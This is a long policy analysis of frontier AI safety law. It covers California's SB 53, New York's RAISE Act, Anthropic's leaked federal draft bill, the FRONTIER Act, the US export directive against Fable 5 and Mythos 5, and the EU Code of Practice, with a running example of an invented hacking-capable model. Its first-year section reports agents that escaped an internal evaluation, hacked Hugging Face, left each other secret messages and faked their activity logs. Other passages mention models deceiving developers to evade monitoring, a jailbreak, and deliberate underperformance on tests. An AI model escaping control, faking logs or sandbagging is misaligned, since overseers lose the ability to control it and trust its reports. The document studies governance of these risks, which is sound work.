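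*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that a company has no duty under the law to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on the market. That is true of the law's own standards, but a company that has promised in its framework to add safeguards or withdraw a model breaks the law if it doesn't. The legal force of SB 53 therefore depends on how much each company has promised, and a vague framework carries less legal risk for the company than a precise one.

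A large developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law appears to let a company weaken a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and explain the change a few weeks later. This would embarrass the company, and the law relies mostly on publicity to hold developers to their frameworks.

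At or before each release, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use.

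All frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
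- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

If a gang copied Tern's weights on Monday and had hurt nobody by Friday, the developer would not have to report the theft, even though it would be useful for the state to know by then. The law's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition of an incident, which includes thefts that lead to property damage. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents, and let them report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law to the attorney general.

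Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, rising to 30% for repeat offences, so a first offence involving a model with $500 million in computing costs could have brought a $50 million penalty. A company that would lose more than $50 million for each month of delay will not change its plans over $1 million. Published frameworks may matter more in private lawsuits, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place and a company that has described a danger in detail will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

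### The first year

The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the law, alleged that OpenAI broke it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said the new model had reached that level and OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

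OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without help. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model. That report, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), describes the model as able to take on long-running tasks, though this may not be the degree of autonomy OpenAI meant.

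OpenAI wrote the threshold, then explained what it meant on the day it released the model in question. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't excuse failing to follow a framework on the same grounds. A court would have to decide what the original sentence required. If the sentence was ambiguous, OpenAI might well win, and other companies would learn that loose drafting protects them.

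A harder case came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models had escaped from an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the breach with each kind of critical safety incident. Nobody had died or been injured, and the financial loss was limited, so only the category covering deception by a model could apply. They thought it arguable that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the evaluation was not designed to provoke what happened. It looked hardest to prove that the breach showed materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same way, so the same problem exists there.

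At a hearing on 10 August, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, independent investigators found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Their findings make the case for deception considerably stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote or the official spoke. They are weaker evidence on whether the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased, since a company could argue that the agents only revealed an existing danger.

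Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that officials need incident reports to find out whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous, but under SB 53 a developer must determine this before it has to report anything. The developer also makes the first judgement about its own case.

Outsiders have little means of checking compliance. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

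The breach quickly changed the politics. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, called for amendments to SB 53 that would "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

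### Whether small harms should add up

The single-incident rule leaves a smaller gap in safety frameworks than the six chemical attacks suggest. A model that can help six strangers kill ten people each can probably help one of them kill 60, so its developer already has to treat that capability as a catastrophic risk. The rule matters more when a capability causes great harm through many small incidents but is unlikely to cause that much harm in a single one.

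For example, if unsupervised agents running on one model carried out 20,000 thefts averaging $60,000, the victims would lose $1.2 billion in total. Each victim would see an ordinary fraud, and police forces in different countries might never connect the cases. The developer could find the pattern in its own records, but SB 53 would not require it to report the thefts, because no single one came close to $1 billion.

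A narrow law is still defensible. If people use a model to commit thefts, the company can change it after the first few hundred, but changing it after the first engineered pandemic may be too late. Courts and the police already deal with fraud and individual injuries. Under a broader law, regulators would also need rules for adding harms together, including how long to keep counting and which crimes to count together. A company with hundreds of millions of users could pass almost any threshold if the count ran long enough.

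That last worry is not serious, because SB 53's list of conduct already excludes bad advice, encouragement of self-harm and most other everyday harms connected with chatbots. Adding up the harm from autonomous thefts and expert help with chemical weapons would not turn it into a general product-safety law. The argument that other institutions will notice small harms is also weaker for these cases than for the deaths alleged in the ChatGPT lawsuits, where families knew which product to blame.

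Some supporters of the law value it mainly as a source of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to learn about AI's risks before legislators commit to stricter rules that might be wrong. Its support is unsurprising, since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its thirteen authors, co-led the governor's working group. But the report also recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Anthropic's letter supporting the bill argued instead that without legal disclosure duties, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. Disclosure duties could help prevent this regardless of how the law counts casualties.

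The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that the law is too narrow because its revenue test exempts small developers from most duties even if their models are just as dangerous. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The governor's working group had made the same complaint, and it is a good one. The business groups also wanted 60 days to correct violations and called a $1 million penalty excessive for what could be a paperwork error.

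A sensible compromise would use a wider definition for reports than for safety planning. Arnold and Llerena make a similar argument, that a law with light reporting duties can cover more kinds of harm. Filing a short description of a string of thefts takes a company little effort, and SB 53's supporters want the state to collect this sort of evidence. Restoring the July draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would help with organised campaigns, but covering harm caused by unconnected criminals who use the same model would require a separate rule, such as a yearly total for each model.

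Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would make a much bigger change. It would lower the bar from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). It would also let a state agency shut models down in an emergency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that it would place evaluators inside companies and reduce the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. With a bar of one death or serious injury, it would hardly matter whether six attacks were one incident or six, since each would count by itself. That bar is good for deciding what to report but worse for deciding what a safety framework should concentrate on, because a risk of one serious injury would have the same legal label as a risk of a million deaths.

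## Stopping a release: New York's RAISE Act, a federal draft and US government requests

SB 53 lets California fine developers for breaking their published promises, but it gives no official the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have made some releases illegal. A year later the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models by treating access to them as an export. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill in which Anthropic proposed that a federal judge decide when the government may block a model.

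### New York's ban and its repeal

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition did not require all the harm to come from a single incident, so six separate chemical attacks with the same model might have counted together.

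"Deploying" included a developer's own use of a model, except for training and testing, so a company could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only to run its own business.

Developers judged the risk of a release themselves and did not need official approval. The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation, and ask a court for an injunction (an order to stop). Developers had to publish a safety plan and keep their test results, but they did not have to send those results to anyone, so the attorney general would have struggled to build a case before a release. An injunction after the release could still have shut down a closed model, but not an open-weight one.

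The ban was also weaker against misuse than it looks. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm, and the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence". In ordinary negligence law, a harm can be foreseeable without being probable, as the harbour fire was. A developer would have argued that a terrorist attack is not a probable result of selling a chatbot. The state's best answer would have been that only the other person's conduct had to be probable, and it is quite probable that some criminals will try to misuse a popular model, even if few succeed.

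A court is unlikely to settle that argument, because the amended Act no longer contains the ban. The original was enacted on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* by the law firm Cooley. The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so the ban may technically have been in force for about a week in March. The amended version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its wording comes from California's law.

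| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50, in a single incident |
| Release that creates an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| What the attorney general can seek | Fines and an injunction | Fines |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if the computation cost more than $5 million | Covered only if they pass 10^26 operations themselves |
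| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Cooley also lists an annual outside audit and protections for whistleblowers among the deletions, but the bill that passed in June 2025 contained neither.

The RAISE Act's closest remaining provision to a ban is a registration requirement. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement of its corporate names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Once a developer has done this, the Act does not forbid it from releasing a model, even one that it has publicly reported could help someone kill thousands of people, unless it promised in its own safety framework to hold such a model back. An older New York statute lets the attorney general ask a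 court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, but releasing a dangerous model is no longer illegal in itself.

Gounardes (2025), the ban's sponsor, argued for it by comparing AI without basic safeguards to a car with no seatbelt or airbags. American law requires seatbelts in new cars, whereas the amended Act roughly allows developers to release AI without such safeguards as long as they publish their views on them.

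Anthropic, one of the bill's critics, complained in 2025 that some of its main definitions were too broad or unclear for a company to know how to comply, and that the state might punish a company without first letting it correct a fault in its safety plan. There was also a case for matching California, since companies could then follow one set of procedures in both states.

The complaint that the ban was vague was fair, but it applies to most safety law. Courts decide whether drug companies, builders and drivers behaved reasonably without a statute that lists every precaution. The ban's greater weakness was that New York had nobody qualified to judge a frontier model. The amended Act creates a specialist office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developer fees, which can write further rules on reporting. The office will have people who can recognise a dangerous release, but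 the state no longer has the power to stop one.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic published a framework asking Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks, as Quartz (2026) reported. It then turned the framework into a draft bill for a small number of congressional offices, and Politico published the draft on 16 October.

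Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic took the figures from California law, but its draft omits the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that California's law also covers. As a result, the court apparently could not block a model for helping people make nerve gas.

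The test concerns what a model might do next, so the government would not have to wait for a catastrophe before acting. A break-in that cost its victim $5 million could be good evidence that the same model might cause a billion-dollar one. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) overlooked this when it joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage didn't seem to be a problem. The word "imminent" in the test is a much bigger obstacle to stopping a release than the size of the thresholds.

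Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. To block the model, Commerce would then have to take its own evidence to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., where a judge would decide.

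Both the urgent report and the order therefore require imminent danger. An evaluator that found a severe danger likely to develop over the next two years would have no duty to send Commerce this report, and Commerce could not get an order even if it learned of the danger some other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that the evaluator, which the company chooses, would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

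Evaluators could also certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, who expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that paid for ratings could switch to a more generous agency, even though no fee formally depended on a good rating.

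In court, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, so a judge with no background in AI would have to weigh the technical evidence afresh. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since Commerce's case would be mostly about it, but the developer's lawyers could cite its omission from the draft.

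The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including California's and New York's. It would not override child-safety or civil-rights laws, but it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

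Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft but promised changes. He argued that halting a model is a substantial power that needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company admitted its wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Cimino also said it was probably time to revisit the harm thresholds.

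Cimino compared the proposed procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace law is tougher, because it allows the government to get a temporary order before the employer has been heard. The order lasts at most five days, after which the employer can contest it. Anthropic could adopt the same rule for models. A mistaken order would cost the developer five days' sales. But if the government was right and the developer was about to publish the weights, five days of argument before any order would give the developer time to publish them, which would make the case pointless.

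It is unclear whether the draft would stop the government from using export controls to block a model. TechSpot reports that no other department or agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, but Cimino says the bill would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the government could avoid going to a judge by calling its order an export control, as it did in June. If the draft does restrict export controls, it would remove the only power the government has used to take a frontier model off the market.

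### The FRONTIER Act

The main alternative to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, and Trahan agreed partly because of Mythos's hacking ability.

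The June draft took its definition of catastrophic risk largely from the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under those laws, a risk must be foreseeable and material but need not be imminent, so a danger that might take two years to develop can count. The definition determines what companies must plan for and disclose, whereas Anthropic's test is for blocking a model. Even so, Hashim judges that a dangerous model would be much harder to block under Anthropic's draft than under the FRONTIER Act.

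The rival bill also sets standards for evaluators and requires them to hold a licence. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the June draft gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversight and $300 million over three years to carry it out. The Center is a Commerce Department office that already tests models with the companies' consent. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a company that broke the rules for a whole year could owe $365 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Penalties that large might change a release decision even without an injunction.

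Both bills would override California's and New York's frontier AI laws. But in the June draft, the transparency and auditing rules and the freeze on the broadest state powers would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. A divided Congress could therefore let the federal rules lapse. But the expiry would also keep a mistake made in 2026 from binding the states indefinitely, which is valuable when models change so quickly.

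Anthropic's draft is better in places. Hashim praises its provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on the automation of AI research. Anthropic could offer these provisions as amendments to the FRONTIER Act without asking Congress to accept its test for blocking a model.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable was a limited version of Mythos 5, a more advanced model that the company had made available to very few users because of fears about hacking. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

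Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order under which the government could examine advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developers agreed. Two days before the directive, Anthropic had published a request for the government to have legal power to block models. The directive subjected Anthropic to a block without the legal process it had requested. Anthropic said that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the directive had not followed such a process.

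The directive cited national security but did not specify the concern. Anthropic traced it to a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's refusals. According to the company's account, *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), the technique worked only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic reviewed it and found that it revealed only minor, known software flaws. The company added that other public models could do the same.

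This is a marginal-risk argument whose baseline includes competitors' models. If it is correct, withdrawing Fable protected almost nobody. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and a technique that works in narrow circumstances may soon work more widely once other people improve it. The government may also have known something about attackers that it could not share. Without published evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the withdrawal was a sensible precaution or a mistake.

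The government used an export control, a power designed to keep sensitive technology from other countries. American export law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the directive could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. If the directive relied on the main export statute, passed in 2018, Anthropic had few ways to get a court to examine the evidence, because Congress exempted most decisions under that statute from ordinary judicial review. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

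The danger Anthropic described has little to do with users' nationality. As written, the directive would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak while cutting off a hospital in Canada. Americans lost access too only because Anthropic decided to disable the models for everyone.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The controls had lasted 18 days. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, wrote that Commerce never explained them and that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic therefore has a reason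 to suspect a grudge, though the order of events doesn't prove one.

It also helps explain the October draft. Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it. Mowshowitz, who is no less critical of the draft, thinks the June directive permanently damaged America's relations with its allies and the reputation of its technology. He would prefer a formal power to take a model down immediately, subject to a quick court challenge. That seems right, because a judge who saw the government's evidence within a week could have ended the Fable episode early or given the public some reason to believe it was justified.

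The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of its GPT-5.6 model. A company can legally refuse such a request, and vetting under the executive order is also voluntary. But a developer that wants government contracts, or fears that it too could receive an export directive, may not feel free to refuse. Informal requests are quick to make and easy to reverse, which is useful when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. However, they can leave no order for a court to review and no stated threshold for the next developer to plan around.

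### Unreasonable, foreseeable and imminent risk

Applying the legal tests to a single model makes their differences easier to see. Tern, the invented model from the first section, can break into well-defended networks. Suppose it can do so without supervision, and its safeguards stop eight in ten of the criminal groups it would otherwise help. Suppose also that, as a result, it adds 0.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack costing just over $1 billion. The expected loss is about $8 million a year, and its developer still wants to release it.

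The risk is foreseeable because the developer described it in a threat model. It would still be foreseeable even if the safeguards stopped 99 out of 100 groups. A law that banned every release with a foreseeable risk of catastrophe would ban almost any model that was good at hacking or biology, however well the developer protected it. California and New York avoid this by adding the word "material" and by using the test to decide what a company must plan for and disclose. Under their laws, Tern's developer would publish a summary of the danger and release the model.

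Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on how much it would cost to reduce. Suppose better monitoring would stop nine groups in ten and halve the added risk, saving $4 million a year in expected losses. Under Learned Hand's rule, releasing Tern without the monitoring would be careless if the monitoring cost $3 million a year, but not if it cost $30 million. A judge applying New York's original ban could have ordered the developer to add the monitoring before selling Tern, instead of keeping the model off the market permanently.

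By the same reasoning, larger harms justify much more expensive precautions. If Tern added 0.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar pandemic, the expected loss would be $8 billion a year, and almost any effective precaution would be worth its price. The developer would dispute every number, and New York's test would have made judges settle those disputes with weak evidence, but they would at least have been the right disputes to settle.

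Under a strict test, the risk from Tern would almost certainly not count as imminent. A 0.8% chance of catastrophe in a year is about one in 45,000 on any given day. Even a 50% chance in a year is only about one in 500 on any given day, which few people would call imminent. The harm would count as imminent if police found a gang using Tern inside a water utility's network, but by then the gang's access would have to be cut off within minutes, and a hearing in Washington would take too long.

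Courts have sometimes read "imminent" more broadly. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the US Supreme Court said that a danger can be imminent if the threat exists now, even if its effects come later. On that reading, Tern could pose an imminent risk from the day it went on sale with weak safeguards, and Anthropic's draft would be far less restrictive than its critics fear. A bill meant for emergencies should not leave the word's meaning to the first judge who hears a case, particularly when one reading makes the power nearly useless.

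A better definition could come from the workplace safety law, under which a danger is imminent if it could kill or seriously hurt someone immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. For a closed model, the government usually has time, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw access after release. But once Tern's developer published the weights, no order could retrieve the copies. If the developer planned to publish them tomorrow, a judge using the workplace definition could treat the risk as imminent today, even if the first attack was likely to be years away.

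## The European Union's Code of Practice and acceptable systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets no figure for deaths or damage, so the EU can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model without first showing that more than 50 people might die. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to do it. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must set its own limit on acceptable risk and hold back any model that exceeds it.

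### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The Act treats risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of that part of the Act, a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they do harm, or could do "reasonably foreseeable" harm, to people's health, safety, security or basic rights, or to society in general.
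- It can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model and the people who use their products.

The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of an AI system, but not "reasonably foreseeable" by itself. Such misuse is a use that the developer didn't intend but that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. A court would therefore probably count a criminal group's use of Tern, the invented model from the first section, as reasonably foreseeable. New York's original ban was narrower, because it required another person's conduct to be foreseeable as a "probable consequence".

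Leaving out a casualty figure closes some of the gaps in California's law. The six separate chemical attacks could together count as a significant effect on public safety, and the 20,000 thefts by unsupervised agents might qualify too. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, a copy of the relevant part of the Act's preamble, mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and effects on democratic processes. But nobody can tell from the Act whether a model likely to contribute to 30 deaths poses a systemic risk.

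The legal definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models, so its baseline moves as models improve, which is a familiar problem with marginal risk. Suppose Tern is one of only three models that can break into a well-defended network, and two years later every cheap model can do it. The danger to the water utility is at least as great as before, but Tern's developer could argue that it is no longer systemic because it is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

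The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the duties to stay narrow. They said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act identifies these companies by the computation used to train their models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California and New York. A company can contest the presumption by showing that the model, given its capabilities, poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk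 if it is just as capable or has an equivalent impact.

The drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years and urged the Commission to use its power to update the threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties apply to open-source models with systemic risk, so a company cannot avoid them by publishing the weights. Other open-source models may be exempt from some of the basic rules.

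### From a list of risks to an estimate

A signatory first writes a safety framework, then fully assesses each model before release and again if something important changes, such as the tools the model can use.

The company begins the assessment by listing risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and working out which are systemic. The Code gives examples, including major accidents, concentration of power and harm to public mental health. The last is relevant to chatbots accused of encouraging suicide. A company whose product contributed to 50 separate deaths a year would at least have to consider whether that was a systemic risk, which SB 53 does not require.

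Whatever the company finds, it must also assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps cause an attack or accident, for instance by making such weapons much easier to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
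- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The Code's list of systemic risks includes manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. The Code also defines cyber offence more broadly, covering any model that enables an attack, however closely the criminals supervise it. Neither the Code's list nor California's definition covers help with planning a truck bombing. A signatory might identify that risk in its own search for risks to public security, but could argue that the necessary advice doesn't require a frontier model.

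For each risk, the company writes scenarios in which the model leads to harm. The Code requires an "appropriate" number at an appropriate level of detail, so a company could write anywhere from two to two hundred pages on a cyberattack. The scenarios determine how hard the testers must try. In Tern's case, the testers would need at least the skill and tools of the criminal group in the scenario, and they would have to guard against the model deliberately underperforming on the tests.

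The testers also need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most tests. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already passed or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

Finally, the company estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It can use numbers, such as a percentage and a sum in euros, or words, such as "moderate", or "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". One company might use "unlikely" for a chance of one in 50 and another for one in 50,000. The Code requires a risk estimate but does not ensure that anyone can compare it with a limit or with another company's estimate.

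### What Commitment 4 requires

Commitment 4 covers the decision on whether systemic risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define tiers of danger based on what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as a model's tendency to deceive or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached, so that the company has planned for a more dangerous model than its current one. For other systemic risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

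The framework must explain how the company uses the tiers to decide what is acceptable, and justify that choice for each risk and for all of them together. The company must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.

The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or will foreseeably soon stop being acceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model, and then repeat the assessment. A danger likely to develop over the next year could therefore stop a release, whereas Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the US government act only on an imminent danger.

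Commitment 4 lets the company decide how many tiers to have, where to put them, how large the margin should be and which baseline to use. Most importantly, it never defines "acceptable". The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk, but that definition doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

### Tern's cyber risk, step by step

Suppose Tern's developer has signed the Code and uses these invented tiers for cyber offence.

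| Tier | Result in tests | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks into a poorly defended practice network in under 20% of attempts | Ordinary refusals |
| 2 | Breaks into a poorly defended network in at least 20% of attempts | Stronger refusals and monitoring of users |
| 3 | Breaks into a well-defended network in at least 20% of attempts | Tier 2 measures, identity checks and no open weights |
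| 4 | Takes over a utility's practice control systems, without human help, in at least 20% of attempts | No release |

The testers have Tern attack a well-defended network 40 times, and it succeeds six times, or 15%, which would put it in tier 2. But with so few attempts, the true rate could be more than a quarter, and a determined gang might get better results than the testers did. The developer anticipated this in its framework, which treats any result above 10% as having reached the 20% line, so Tern is in tier 3.

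Tern also fails all 40 attempts on the utility's control systems. At the 95% confidence level, its true success rate there is at most about 7%, so Tern stays out of tier 4 even with the margin.

The developer adds the tier 3 safeguards and has people try to defeat them. As in the first section, it estimates that Tern would then add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack. Its own limit is 0.5 percentage points, so it judges the risk acceptable and releases Tern.

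The Code did not require that half-point limit. The developer could have argued, without stating a probability, that tier 3 is acceptable with identity checks and monitoring. A competitor could also have set the lines at 60% and used the same margin of half the line. With identical test results, its model would be in tier 2 at most, and its tier 2 rules would not stop it from publishing the weights. It would still have measurable tiers, a margin and a level not yet reached. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, could dispute the competitor's justification but couldn't point to a numerical limit in the Code that the competitor had broken.

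### Who should choose the acceptable level

The main criticism of this arrangement is that the company that profits from a release also decides how much danger the public should accept. The people who could be harmed, such as those who depend on a water utility, have no say. A developer that is losing customers to a competitor also has a reason to judge more risk acceptable.

Defenders can reply that the company has to draw the line before it knows which result it will want. Once Tern has cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the launch date is public, almost any test result can seem tolerable, but a line chosen a year earlier is harder to argue with. The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, which makes it harder to claim later that the danger was a surprise.

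How well this works depends on when the company can change its threshold for acceptable risk. It must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. The first framework should therefore usually exist before the final tests end. But the company can change it later if it explains the change in a log and gives the AI Office the new version within five working days of approving it.

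It is unclear whether the two-week deadline also covers such changes. If it doesn't, Tern's developer could see the test results on Monday, raise the threshold to 60% on Tuesday and release the model on Wednesday, and the AI Office might learn of the new threshold the following week. Even if the deadline does cover such changes, tests that take 20 working days would be at least half finished when it arrived.

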